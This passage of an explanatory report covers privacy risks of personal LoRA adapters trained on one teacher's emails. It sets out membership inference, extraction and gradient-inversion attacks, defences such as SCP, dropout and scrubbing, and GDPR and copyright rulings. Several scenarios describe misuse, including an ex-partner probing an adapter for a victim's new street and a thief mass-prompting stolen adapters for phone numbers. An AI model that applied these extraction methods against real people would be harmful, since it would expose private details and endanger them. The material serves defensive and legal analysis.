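I is the identity matrix, so multiplying G by it leaves G unchanged. With suitable starting values, AᵀA equals I on average, so the second term behaves like random noise around the true gradient. The noise gets stronger as the rank gets lower, and for large matrices its distribution is close to a bell curve.

But DP-SGD draws new noise at every step and doesn't publish it, while this version of LoRA uses the same A throughout. An adapter file normally contains both A and B, so anyone who downloads it knows the supposed noise. B is then a sum of gradients multiplied by a known matrix, with nothing random added to hide a text's contribution.

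The proof also depends on conditions that Marek couldn't easily check. The accumulated gradient has to be large enough in every output direction, and the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of steps grows. The proof doesn't cover ordinary LoRA training, which changes A as well.

Hu, Düngler and colleagues prove that LoRA without added noise isn't differentially private in general. Two datasets that differ by one record can produce different gradients. The random projection A would hide the difference only if every random direction in A were perpendicular to it, which has zero probability. Some pairs of datasets can therefore never produce the same result, which makes ε infinite. The first step of ordinary LoRA training has the same problem.

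Another test of this used image classifiers and an attacker who knew every training record except one and could choose that record. Over 2,000 trials, the AUC was above 0.99 at every rank from 16 to 512. That attacker is far stronger than a stranger on a model hub, but differential privacy has to hold against such attackers too.

In Malekmohammadi and Farnadi's own experiments, the protection varied by dataset. They trained GPT-2 for 20 passes on each of three datasets. On Enron emails, the test's AUC was 0.876 for full fine-tuning, 0.757 for ordinary LoRA and 0.614 for LoRA with a fixed A. On Penn Treebank news text, the figures were 0.963, 0.961 and 0.952. With a fixed A, the test detected 56% of the news training texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. If δ is small, that result requires an ε of at least 4.

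*Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs* found that LoRA leaked about as little as DP-SGD for most of training, then gradually leaked more. This doesn't establish a privacy guarantee for LoRA. The comparison used DP-SGD with a noise ratio of only 0.1, and if that means σ = 0.1, DP-SGD's own guarantee was extremely weak.

Low rank does help once training adds real noise. Hu, Düngler and colleagues show that a random projection to a few dimensions usually preserves only a small part of the difference one record makes, so the same amount of noise hides the record better. In their image experiments, this improved accuracy over ordinary DP-SGD when ε was small, but the advantage disappeared as ε grew.

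### Protecting the output instead of the weights

Segal and colleagues developed SCP, a defence that combines the predictions of two models trained on separate halves of the data, without adding noise to the training. If a secret appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half can make the combined prediction less likely to reveal it.

At each position, SCP takes the two models' probabilities for every possible next token and divides each one by the geometric mean of that model's probabilities. It then keeps the values for the ten tokens that tuning influenced most and resets the rest to the base model's values. Finally, it takes the lower of the two models' values for each token and rescales the results into probabilities.

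An example in the paper shows why dividing by the typical probability matters. Suppose one model has memorized the next digit and gives it a probability of 0.91, with 0.01 for each of the other nine, while a second model gives every digit 0.1. Taking the lower raw probability for each digit and rescaling leaves the memorized digit at 0.53, because the first model gives the other digits such low probabilities. With the division, the memorized digit's probability falls to 0.15. If the same probabilities applied to every digit of a ten-digit number, the chance of sampling the complete number would fall from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 190 million.

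SCP reduced the average number of digits leaked per ID number from 9.79 to 0.39 on the LoRA adapter, compared with 0.11 for guessing. With full fine-tuning, it reduced the share of ID numbers leaked in full from 73% to less than 0.1%.

The protection was weaker for ordinary text. Given the actual opening of a mathematical abstract from its training data, a fully fine-tuned model predicted the next token correctly 84% of the time without SCP and 46% with it. For abstracts the model hadn't trained on, the rate was 38%. SCP didn't reduce next-token accuracy on unseen text. On the mathematical abstracts, accuracy was 50% with SCP and 47% for one of the two models alone.

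The guarantee limits how much more SCP can favor a token than either model does, after the division by typical probability. It's useful only if at least one model hasn't learned the secret. Marek's address appears in 40 emails, so a random split would almost certainly put it in both halves. She could put all 40 in the same half, as Segal and colleagues suggest doing with similar texts. That wouldn't work for the phone number in her signature, which is in every email.

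SCP also protects the data only if attackers have to query the models through it. The two trained models still contain whatever they memorized, and SCP only changes how they produce an answer. If Marek uploaded both adapters with instructions for combining them, a stranger could load one on its own and extract the numbers. SCP can't be merged into a single adapter file, because it compares the two models' predictions at every token.

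She could instead train a third adapter on many emails generated by the protected pair, and upload only that one. Segal and colleagues didn't test this. Their limit applies to each token separately, so small differences could add up over thousands of emails until an attacker can detect them. DP-SGD's protection doesn't depend on how people use the file, because the noise is already in the weights when she uploads it.

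## Training choices and control of access

Several measures reduce leakage and are far less burdensome than differential privacy. None offers a guarantee, so the evidence for each depends on how strong an attack researchers tested it against.

### Dropout, layer choice and weight decay

Ran and colleagues tried three easy changes to how they trained their Llama-2 adapters, one at a time. The first was dropout, which switches off a random share of the adapter's units at each training step so that the adapter can't depend on any particular combination of them. They normally used 5% dropout and tested rates as high as 99%.

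The second was to leave some weight matrices without an adapter, adjusting the rank to keep the number of trained weights about the same. The MLP part of each Llama-2 layer has "up" and "gate" matrices, which expand the data passing through, and a "down" matrix, which shrinks it again. The third was weight decay, which pulls the adapter's weights towards zero during training.

The table shows the AUC of the best membership test. The last row comes from a separate comparison in which the base model was compressed to four bits per weight during training.

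| Training choice | AG News | OAsst | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal settings | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Dropout of 85% | 0.686 | 0.663 | 0.736 |
| Dropout of 95% | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.691 |
| Dropout of 99% | 0.553 | 0.543 | 0.602 |
| No adapter on gate matrices | 0.685 | 0.672 | 0.710 |
| No adapter on gate or up matrices | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.654 |
| Weight decay of 0.1 | 0.766 | 0.721 | 0.777 |
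| Four-bit base model | 0.735 | 0.695 | 0.751 |

A dropout rate of 95% lowered the AUC by up to 0.154 compared with no dropout. The loss on unseen news articles stayed at 1.098, and the loss on medical questions rose only from 0.950 to 0.959. At 99% dropout, the AUC on news was close to the 0.539 that differential privacy gave at ε = 10, and the loss was lower, at 1.108 compared with 1.223 for differential privacy.

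That comparison holds only for the tests Ran and colleagues used. A stronger test, such as Ilić and colleagues', might find more in a high-dropout adapter. Three passes over Marek's 600 emails also give far fewer updates than the news adapters had. With 95% of the units off in each update, she might need many more passes to get a good imitation, and the extra passes could undo some of the protection.

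Leaving out both the gate and up matrices lowered the AUC by 0.145 on news, 0.121 on medical questions and 0.093 on chat. Ran and colleagues give the range as 0.121 to 0.145 in their text, which omits the chat result in their table. Quality hardly changed on news and chat but fell moderately on medical questions. An adapter on the down matrices alone had an AUC of only 0.585 on news, with a loss of 1.110. So although adapters on the MLP parts can store more than adapters on the attention parts, the membership risk here came mainly from the gate and up matrices, not from all three MLP matrices.

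Weight decay made no difference, probably because it was so weak. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a decay of 0.1 multiplies each weight by 0.99999 per update, which shrinks it by less than 2% over the 1,875 updates of a news adapter. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect from much stronger decay.

Wang and Li recommend a moderate dropout rate and a moderate value for the constant that sets the strength of the adapter's correction (a in the LoRA formula). They suggest that a larger constant may increase word-for-word copying, so a hobbyist who raises it because the imitation seems too weak may also make the adapter leak more.

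### When to stop training

Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, found that stopping training when the loss on unseen texts stops falling, a common rule, is often too late to prevent memorisation. They fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion weights on up to 5,000 texts for up to eight passes. After each pass, they gave the model 12 to 20 tokens from a training text and checked whether it wrote the next 20 exactly. Such recitation rose sharply in the first few passes, often well before the loss on unseen texts reached its lowest point.

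They also scored each text by how many runs of four, five or six tokens in the model's continuation matched the real one. Texts that the model was about to memorize usually scored higher than texts it never memorized, so the score served as an early warning. Stopping training when the average score passed 20% reduced recitation with little loss of performance. Adding a penalty for such matches to the training loss cut recitation by up to 40%.

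These experiments used full fine-tuning or trained only a model's last layers, so the 20% threshold may not apply to LoRA. An average can also hide a serious leak. If Marek's adapter completely memorized one of her 600 emails, the average would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. She would do better to test the passages she most wants to keep private.

Stopping early helps with adapters too. Bossy and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning throughout training and found that LoRA reproduced less of the training text at similar accuracy, so slower learning doesn't fully explain its advantage. But Kandpal and colleagues found that LoRA does little to hide whose writing a model was trained on.

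### Cleaning the text first

Removing repeated text is one of the better-supported measures. In *Forget to Flourish*, Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned a version of Llama-2 that they had altered to leak more. They then tried to recover 500 passages containing personal details by prompting the model with each passage's opening words. They recovered 32 when each passage appeared once in the training data, 107 when it appeared three times and 402 when it appeared ten times. For news texts, the number rose from 177 with one copy to 457 with ten.

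Marek should expect lower numbers than these, which come from an altered model and full fine-tuning, but Bossy and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary adapters of rank 64 and above. A program that deletes duplicate emails would miss her repeated phone number, because it appears in emails that are all different. She needs to strip out the signatures and the quoted replies. She loses little by doing this, since her email program can add the signature, and it also keeps most of her colleagues' sentences out of the adapter.

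Another option is to leave a detail, such as a phone number, in the text but exclude its tokens from the loss. The model then reads the number as context, but training doesn't directly push it to write the number. Two earlier results suggest that this would help. Huang and colleagues' adapters revealed much less about patients when the loss covered only the doctors' replies, and Szep and colleagues found that when names appeared only in a model's input, the tuned model could produce few more of them than the untuned model could. Neither study masked individual details within text that the model was learning to write. Slack and Al Moubayed noted that related methods that skip some tokens during training often fail to stop a model from memorizing whole passages, especially when the data contains many duplicates.

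Marek could also have a program find and delete personal details. Furukawa and Oprea found that such scrubbing detected email addresses fairly well but missed nearly half of the mentions of locations. It sometimes missed street addresses and postal codes or labeled them as people's names. It also deleted useful text, such as medication quantities that looked like dates of birth.

If a scrubbing program misses half of all locations, an address that appears in 40 emails will probably still be in about 20 of them. Unlike a company that scrubs strangers' data, Marek knows her own address and can search for it. But she is less likely to remember every private detail her colleagues have mentioned.

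People may also guess a deleted detail from what is left, such as an email address that follows from Marek's name. A fair test of scrubbing would compare guesses made using the cleaned adapter with those made using the base model, since scrubbing can't remove information already in the base model. Scrubbing also does little to prevent attribute inference, because the test strips and snack times would still be in the emails.

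### Device, service or public file

Whatever Marek does in training, she can also limit who is able to use the adapter. The table compares three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Membership inference | Extraction | Attribute inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter stays on her device | Not possible for outsiders | Only what appears in messages she sends | Only from messages she sends |
| A service returns written answers only | Harder, but not ruled out | Possible with a suitable prompt | Possible by counting what the model writes about |
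| Anyone can download the file | Possible with exact probabilities | Possible, with unlimited attempts | Possible from answers, activations and weights |

Keeping the adapter on the phone gives the most protection, as long as backups don't copy it elsewhere and nobody steals the phone. Marek can also read each draft and take out anything private before she sends it.

Most membership tests in the literature can't be run on a service that returns only text. Ran and colleagues' tests need the loss on a user's input, which they point out commercial services don't report. But one version of Lu and colleagues' test used only the model's written answers, and extraction and attribute inference also need only text.

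A service can limit how many messages each visitor generates, but the limit works much better against free sampling than against a good prompt. In the earlier door-code example, a visitor limited to 100 messages a day would need 250 days on average to see the code by free sampling, but would probably need only one message with the right prompt.

The service can also filter phone numbers and addresses out of its answers. Furukawa and Oprea point out that filters restrict what the interface releases but leave the memorized data in the model. Raising the temperature, which makes the output more random, also needs no retraining, but *Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* reports that it gives only modest protection.

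If Marek publishes the file, none of these controls applies, because anyone who downloads it can remove the filter and run the model as often as they like. She also cannot recall the copies if she later discovers a leak, whereas she could shut down a website.

### Leaks during training

Personal data can leak during an adapter's training if somebody else takes part. In the simplest case, a provider receives Marek's emails and trains the adapter for her, so it already has the emails and doesn't need to attack the adapter.

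Federated learning is meant to avoid this, because each person's device sends the server only a gradient or weight update. But a gradient depends on the data, and sometimes it reveals the data exactly. For a single unit in the network with weights w and bias b,

∂L/∂w = Σ eᵢyᵢ and ∂L/∂b = Σ eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the list of numbers representing one piece of the data, such as a token or a small square of an image, and eᵢ measures how much the unit's response to that piece affects the loss L. If eᵢ is nonzero for only one piece, dividing the first gradient by the second gives that piece's yᵢ exactly.

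Sami, Sen and colleagues used this fact to attack image models in *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (CVPR 2025). They assumed a malicious server that tampers with both the base model and the adapter weights it supplies. From the gradient of one batch of 32 small images, the server recovered 110 of the 128 squares that made up the images. A much smaller adapter slowed the attack but didn't stop it. The server recovered only one square of an image in the first round of training, but it had the complete image after five rounds.

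Those adapters were small extra layers inserted into the model, not LoRA. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) extended the idea to LoRA and to text. The malicious server sets up the model so that one token dominates each column of the gradient for LoRA's B matrix. This exposes at most r tokens per layer at rank r, but different layers can expose different tokens. The attack can use 11 layers of a 12-layer model, so a rank-16 adapter could expose up to 176 tokens, which is more than a typical email of Marek's contains. An earlier attack, DAGER, worked only if the whole batch had no more tokens than the adapter's rank.

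The tampering may make the model train badly, but Sami and colleagues argue that users might not notice because phones usually do such training overnight. Downloading the base model from its original publisher instead of the server would remove one of the two things the attack relies on.

A server that follows the rules and only looks at the gradients has a harder time reconstructing the training text. *SOMP* (2026) reports better reconstruction from gradients averaged over several examples, but its attack isn't specific to adapters. According to *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026), most existing attacks rely on gradients from full fine-tuning, including those for the layer that turns words into numbers. Adapter training normally freezes that layer, so its gradients aren't sent.

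If Marek joined a scheme to improve a shared model, her updates could reveal her emails even if the finished model didn't. She doesn't face this risk if she trains alone on her phone.

### Secure protocols and copied adapters

Cryptography can hide the data from the server during training. In some services, a provider has a valuable adapter and a customer has private data, and neither wants to reveal theirs to the other. Existing protocols hide the customer's data from the provider, but at each step they reveal some intermediate results to the customer, such as the model's scores for each answer.

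*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed that a customer can use these results to copy the provider's adapter, even while following the protocol. On one of four classification tasks, the internal representations of one batch of 32 examples were enough to build a copy that agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs. The scores alone gave about 94% agreement.

The second figure is less impressive because, on the three easier tasks, a model that the customer trained on its own examples without any attack already agreed with the provider's adapter on up to 92.2% of inputs. The copies' advantage was clearer on the hardest task, where they agreed with the adapter on 83% to 93% of inputs, compared with at most 72% for the customer's own model.

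Copying the adapter threatens its owner, not the person whose data the customer is protecting. It could also threaten privacy if the provider trained the adapter on other people's writing. Xie and colleagues measured whether the copies chose the same answers, but didn't test whether they contained memorized text.

The VeilTune protocol hides every intermediate result during training. The two parties split each number into two random-looking shares and carry out the whole training step on the shares. In tests, its accuracy was within 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points of ordinary training. After training, though, the provider receives the finished adapter, and the protocol's guarantee does not cover attacks on it. If a provider trained Marek's adapter this way, it would never see her emails during training, but it could later attack the adapter like anyone else who holds the file.

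### Tampered base models

An attacker can alter a well-known base model so that it leaks more about whatever people later train it on, then upload the altered copy to a public hub, where anyone can post models. PreCurious, a 2024 framework by Liu, Wang and colleagues, uses this approach to make membership tests more successful. Ran and colleagues consider the attack demanding because the victim has to use the attacker's copy of the model.

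Rashid and colleagues altered Llama-2 so that it would overfit more to particular texts during later training. The table shows how many of 500 training passages they could then complete.

| Training method and data | Original base model | Altered base model |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, news | 93 | 177 |
| LoRA, news | 6 | 18 |
| Full fine-tuning, personal details | 8 | 32 |
| LoRA, personal details | 0 | 5 |

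For LoRA, the best membership test's AUC rose from 0.746 to 0.811 on news and from 0.692 to 0.767 on the data with personal details. Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate improved much less, from 5.2% to 6.4% on news and from 7.4% to 10.6% on the data with personal details. The altered models predicted unseen text about as well as the original, so a victim wouldn't notice a drop in quality.

LoRA leaked far less than full fine-tuning, even on an altered model. Before altering the model, the attackers also needed either a list of texts to test for or the opening fifth of each of the victim's texts they wanted to extract. Marek's school could have that information, but a stranger usually wouldn't. She can avoid the risk almost entirely by downloading the base model from the organization that made it.

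### Storing less about each person

Some systems reduce or isolate what they store about each user. Sui and colleagues' system stores only eight numbers per user. They mention privacy as a benefit in their ethics statement but do not report testing the system against attacks.

The eight numbers also add little accuracy. On film tagging, accuracy was 64.5% with them and 63.4% without. It fell to 49.7% when the system chose shared components at random for each user instead of using the user's history, so most of the personalization depends on that history. The shared components, trained on other users' data, total about 151 MB, or roughly 75 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, they could store about 19 MB of compressed text from those users.

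*Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes a design that lets a provider delete a user's personal data by deleting one folder. Each user has a folder of 2 to 5 MB that holds everything personal to them, including a rank-4 adapter. The base model and four subject adapters are shared by all users and contain no user data.

One test compared the system's answers without the folder to answers from a system that had never used one. The answers passed as equivalent in 82% of cases for one base model and 89% for the other. The paper attributes the failures to randomness in the generated text, which is plausible because the program never loads the personal files during the test. The pass rates depend heavily on the threshold for equivalence. Halving the threshold would have lowered them to 24% and 17%, respectively.

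Schneider and colleagues argue that the shared parts resist extraction and membership tests because they aren't trained on user data. That follows from the design, as long as nobody later updates those parts with such data. But the researchers didn't run any attacks, and their four users were synthetic. The argument also doesn't cover the personal folder. Even a 2 MB folder holds a million weights at two bytes each, enough to store about 2 million bits of information. Marek's 600 emails contain only about 220,000 bits (60,000 tokens at 3.7 bits each).

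Researchers warn that a thief would need only the folder containing a person's adapter, and could load it straight into a public copy of the base model. They therefore call for encryption, access controls and limits on how long a provider keeps the files. Deleting the folder prevents later thefts but does not affect copies already made.

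## What leakage means in law and for people whose writing is used

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. If Marek's adapter is personal data, a company or school needs a legal basis to store it. She can also ask what the organization holds about her and, in many cases, make it delete the adapter. If the adapter is anonymous, she has none of these rights over it.

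### The European test for AI models

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is made up of the national regulators, set out a test in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for every person in that data, it is very unlikely that anyone will extract their data from the weights or get it, on purpose or by accident, from the model's answers. Regulators have to consider every method that anyone is reasonably likely to use, given its cost, the available technology and what else an attacker may know. Wrong details can also count as personal data, so the insurer's guess that Marek has diabetes might qualify even if he is healthy.

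The EDPB treats some models as personal data without applying this test, because their purpose is to provide information about a person in the training data. Its example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it. Marek's adapter is similarly trained on her emails to mimic her writing. The opinion doesn't mention imitations of writing, but its reasoning seems to apply to them too. If so, her adapter is personal data even if every extraction attack fails.

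The adapter isn't designed to provide information about the pupils and colleagues in Marek's emails, so the two-part test applies to them. The EDPB suggests that regulators look at measures against overfitting, differential privacy, the results of attacks and the ratio of training data to weights. A rank-8 adapter trained on Marek's 60,000 tokens has about 70 weights per token, which leaves plenty of room for memorizing. A failed attack shows only that the model resists that attack, and a public model may need tougher testing than one that only employees can use.

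Marek may be responsible for these other people's data herself. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, an exemption that probably covers an adapter she trains on private messages and keeps on her phone. But the EU's Court of Justice held in the Lindqvist case (2003) that the exemption doesn't cover publishing personal details on a website open to everyone. For the same reason, the exemption probably wouldn't cover uploading the adapter to a public hub.

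### The Hamburg authority's argument

Earlier in 2024, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, by Hamburg's data protection authority, had concluded that large language models store no personal data. In its example, a model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", " Mü" and "ller", none of which reveals anything about a person. The weights record how tokens tend to follow one another across the whole training text, so the fact that "ller" often follows "Mü" is information about German rather than about Mia Müller.

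The authority accepts that fine-tuned models sometimes reproduce training text, but doubts that this makes the model personal data. It reasons that attacks take expertise, that an attacker needs the training data to confirm the output, and that some attacks may be illegal in Germany. These points matter because the Court of Justice disregards ways of identifying someone that are illegal or take disproportionate effort. The authority concludes that people have rights of access and erasure over a system's inputs and outputs, but not over the model.

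This argument is much weaker for a personal adapter. When all the training text comes from Marek, the digits that follow "You can reach me at" are not a general fact about language. Splitting the text into pieces doesn't support the argument either, since an ordinary text file is also stored as numbers that mean nothing individually. The authority adds that no key can fully restore a model's training data, but an attacker who wants a phone number doesn't need the rest of the emails, and can check the number by calling it.

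The argument about illegal methods is also somewhat weaker now. In July, the EDPB published its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) as a draft for public consultation. Under the draft, illegal methods count if there is evidence of a concrete risk that people will use them, for example because nobody enforces the ban. A contractual ban doesn't count as a legal prohibition, so Marek couldn't make her adapter anonymous by uploading it with terms of use that forbid extraction.

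The two positions differ mainly over what happens to the file after training. The Hamburg DPA also wants organizations that fine-tune a model on personal data to have a legal basis and to use as little of that data as possible. It tells organizations that run models to guard against extraction. So a school that trained an adapter on its teachers' emails would have duties under either view. But if the school gave the file to a company, under the Hamburg view the company could store it freely and Marek couldn't demand that the company delete it.

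A third position, from the law firm VISCHER, depends on how a system is used. *Language models with and without personal data* treats the prompt as what identifies a person, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether the users of a particular system are likely to enter such a prompt. This reasoning fits a pupil whose name someone has to type before the model reveals anything, but not Marek, whose name is on the file.

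### An adapter under a false name

The answer is less obvious for the second adapter in the earlier example, which Marek trained on posts about her marriage and uploaded under a false name. Under the EDPB's 2026 draft, the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. A stranger in another country may be unable to find out who wrote the posts, while her husband might recognize her from a few generated messages.

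The draft lists partners, friends, colleagues, neighbors, rogue employees and cybercriminals among the people a regulator may have to consider. It warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify the writer. For data that anyone may use, the test is whether anyone who will have access could identify her. If the adapter is on a public hub, anyone who knows Marek can download it, so it would be hard to defend as anonymous.

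The EDPB also proposes a test for whether an inference about someone comes from the data. The tester compares what can be inferred from the data with what can be inferred from a version made without that person's records. If the inference can be drawn only when the records are included, the data relates to that person. If it can be drawn either way, it comes from knowledge about people in general.

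For a pupil, this would mean retraining Marek's adapter without any email that mentions the pupil and putting the same questions to both adapters. Removing Marek's own data would leave nothing to train on, so the natural comparison for her is the base model. The insurer's guess would count as an inference from her data if the adapter's answers support it and those of the base model, prompted to write as an invented teacher, don't.

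This comparison removes everything about a person at once, as person-level differential privacy does, so a record-level guarantee can't settle the legal question.

### What carries over from copyright

Two courts ruled in November 2025 on whether a model's weights can contain a copy of its training data. In one case, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI and for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters. Simple prompts had made OpenAI's models produce the lyrics of nine German songs. The court held that the lyrics were fixed in the weights, and that this was a reproduction under copyright law even though the model stores only numbers.

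The High Court in London rejected a claim by Getty Images, a picture agency, that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion were an "infringing copy" of its photographs. It found that the model doesn't store the photographs, and that learning from them didn't make the weights a copy. Both rulings were made at first instance, on different facts and under different laws. The High Court didn't have to decide whether the same is true of a model that recites a work on request.

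The Munich court's answer to the objection that weights are only numbers also applies to privacy, and it is directly relevant to the Hamburg argument about tokens. The court's way of proving storage applies to privacy too. If a short prompt produces a long text that matches the original, chance is not a plausible explanation. This reasoning would work for a long email of Marek's or a random ID number, but not for the statement that she is diabetic, which a model could easily make up.

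Other parts of the reasoning don't apply to data protection, because copyright protects the wording of a text, while data protection covers facts about people. An adapter that paraphrases Marek's email about a pupil's illness may reveal the illness without copying any protected wording. A ruling that a model contains no copies therefore doesn't mean the model is anonymous.

The two laws also protect different people. A colleague whose replies Marek quoted may have copyright in those replies as well as data protection rights, but a pupil who is only discussed in the emails has no copyright in them. Copyright also doesn't protect a writer's style, which is mainly what a personal adapter copies.

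### Proposed changes to the EU rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information wouldn't necessarily count as personal data just because somebody could use it to identify someone. The EU's data protection regulators, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), urged lawmakers in February to reject this change.

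The member states rejected the narrower definition of personal data in the negotiating position they agreed on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament still had to settle its own position before final negotiations could start. The narrower definition would hardly have affected an adapter called "Ines Marek's emails", because the name identifies her to everyone. It might have helped someone who holds the adapter with the false name and can't tell who wrote the posts.

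Another part of the package could matter more to people whose writing is used. According to noyb's *AI*, an October 2026 article from a privacy campaign group, companies could generally use personal data for AI without asking, because the law would presume that they have an overriding legitimate interest. The group thinks the remaining safeguards, including a right to object in specific cases, add nothing to what the GDPR already requires. White describes the member states' changes more mildly, as clarifying the legal basis while keeping appropriate safeguards.

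At present, a company that relies on legitimate interest has to show that its use of the data is necessary and that the person's interests don't outweigh it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft from July, apply this test to companies that collect text from websites to train models. These companies may not have to inform each person individually if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A company that scraped one teacher's posts to imitate her could hardly rely on that exception, since it would have only one writer to inform.

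### The United States

California's consumer privacy law addresses the question more directly than the GDPR does. A 2024 amendment, AB 1008, states that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems that can output personal information. This makes an argument like Hamburg's hard to make when a model can produce the details. But the law applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, so it wouldn't cover a hobbyist who trains an adapter on a friend's messages.

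The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has also made companies delete models. It accused Everalbum, which made a photo storage app, of misleading users about face recognition. They settled in 2021, and the order required Everalbum to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Such an order applies only to the company investigated and doesn't give individuals a general right to have models deleted.

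### Access and erasure

Suppose Marek asks a provider what her adapter holds about her. The provider could send her the file, but she couldn't learn anything from its four million numbers. A useful answer would include the emails used to train the adapter, if the provider still has them, and some of what the tuned model writes about her.

A pupil's request would be harder to answer. The provider would have to search its own model by entering the pupil's name and sampling many replies, which is effectively an extraction attack. Finding nothing wouldn't prove that the adapter held no information about the pupil. If the replies did contain such information, the provider would have to work out whether it was true and whether showing it to the pupil would reveal something about Marek.

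Erasure is easy when the adapter is a single file in a user's own folder and the provider also deletes the backups. Removing one colleague from Marek's adapter takes more work, but it's still practical. She can delete the colleague's sentences from her emails and train the adapter again, which may take only a few hours on a phone. To do this, she must have kept the emails, and she must also delete the old adapter.

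Erasing a person's data from a large model remains an unsolved problem. Jameson reports in *Mind the gap* that in October 2026 the UK's data protection regulator set out its expectations for companies developing generative AI models, including on people's rights over their data. But Heaton (2026) reports in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the regulator accepts it is still an open question how people can get their details removed from a trained model. This affects personal adapters too if the provider first trained the shared base model on many users' writing, because deleting Marek's adapter would leave whatever the base model had learned from her.

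Once an adapter is public, nobody can guarantee its erasure. If an organization has published personal data and must then erase it, the GDPR requires it to take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data that the person has requested erasure. A model hub could remove the page and perhaps contact registered users who downloaded the file.

A merged adapter raises a different problem. In the earlier formula, a new user's adapter is w₁ΔW₁ + w₂ΔW₂ + w₃ΔW₃. If Marek is the first donor and withdraws, the service can subtract w₁ΔW₁, but it has to do this before deleting her adapter, because the subtraction requires ΔW₁. The values of w₂ and w₃ would still depend slightly on her adapter, since the search program chose them with it in the mixture.

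The correction could also expose Marek, because anyone who has both the old and new versions of the merged adapter can subtract one from the other to get w₁ΔW₁, her own adapter multiplied by a constant. Replacing another donor at the same time, or choosing new proportions, would obscure her adapter in the difference.

A model trained on text generated by Marek's adapter may still carry traces of her emails, and these can't be subtracted in the same way. The model's owner would have to retrain it without that text, which would require a record of which texts came from her adapter.

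Anyone who uses someone else's adapter may also have to check how it was made. The EDPB expects an organization that deploys a model containing personal data to check that the developer didn't process that data unlawfully, and to check in more detail where the risks are higher. On the Hamburg view, only the developer is responsible for a violation during training. A company that finds an adapter on a hub named after a living person has an obvious reason to ask whether that person agreed to it.

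### Who holds the file

The same adapter can be nearly useless or dangerous, depending on what the person using it already knows and has.

A thief who unlocks Marek's phone can read her emails, so the adapter reveals little more. Leakage matters more if a thief breaks into a provider's server that holds thousands of adapters but no emails. A program could enter the same few prompts into each adapter, such as "You can reach me at" or "My new address is". Even if that worked for only one adapter in a hundred, the thief would get about 100 people's details from 10,000 adapters.

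A former partner has only one adapter but knows far more about its writer. He can begin prompts with real text from Marek's old messages, and what he knows about her life narrows the possible answers. If she has moved to get away from him and he knows which town she lives in, he could put each of its street names into a sentence about her new home and see which one the adapter makes most probable. The test might well pick the wrong street if she mentioned the address only once, but even a short list of likely streets could put her in danger.

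Marek's employer, the school, can run stronger membership tests than an outsider because it has her other emails for comparison. She could still lose her job over a false alarm if the headmaster doesn't understand that the tests can be wrong. The school could also train its own adapter on her work emails and keep sending messages in her voice after she has left.

A platform that trained the adapter already had the emails, so leakage starts to matter when it promises to delete them. If it deletes the emails but keeps the adapter, it may still hold some of their content. Unlike the insurer, a large platform also has thousands of adapters from users whose age, region or health it may already know from their accounts. It could train a classifier on those adapters and use it to infer the same traits for its other users. Such classifiers have performed poorly on text adapters in published experiments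 so far, but none of those experiments had data like this.

A stranger on a model hub usually knows nothing about Marek beyond the name on the file, so the main risk is that they extract a repeated detail, such as her phone number. Nobody can easily tell how often this happens, because a hub may count downloads but can't track what people do with the file on their own computers. If Marek started getting strange calls, she might never learn that her number came from the adapter.

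### Impersonation

Unlike these leaks, impersonation doesn't require the adapter to reveal anything about the emails, so resisting every extraction attack wouldn't prevent it. Because the adapter writes like Marek, someone could use it to ask her colleagues for a password or to send parents a false message about a school trip.

Most defences against leakage don't help against impersonation, because they aim to leave the writer's style intact. Person-level privacy would help, but it would also make the adapter useless to the writer. Extracted details, such as a colleague's nickname, can make a fake more convincing.

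The adapter is most useful to a stranger who wants to impersonate her but has never seen her writing. A former partner with a hundred of her messages needs it less, because they can copy her style by hand or give a few of the messages to a general-purpose model as examples. Some adapters may also imitate their writers badly, as Song and colleagues' tweet scores suggest.

A forger could also use Marek's adapter to generate the anonymous letter, and the headmaster's test could then point to her. For texts sampled from the tuned model, the average of log p_tuned − log p_base is KL(p_tuned‖p_base), which is never negative. So a letter that somebody else generated with her adapter will usually be more probable with the adapter than without it, just as one of her training emails would. The headmaster therefore can't use a high score to distinguish a letter used to train the adapter from one generated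 with it.

Marek would have some legal protection. Even a fake message is information about her if it names her as the sender, and the Hamburg authority agrees that people can have a system's output about them corrected or deleted. But she can use those rights only against someone she can find. She can change a leaked phone number or door code, but anyone with a copy of the adapter can keep imitating her for as long as she writes the way she does now.
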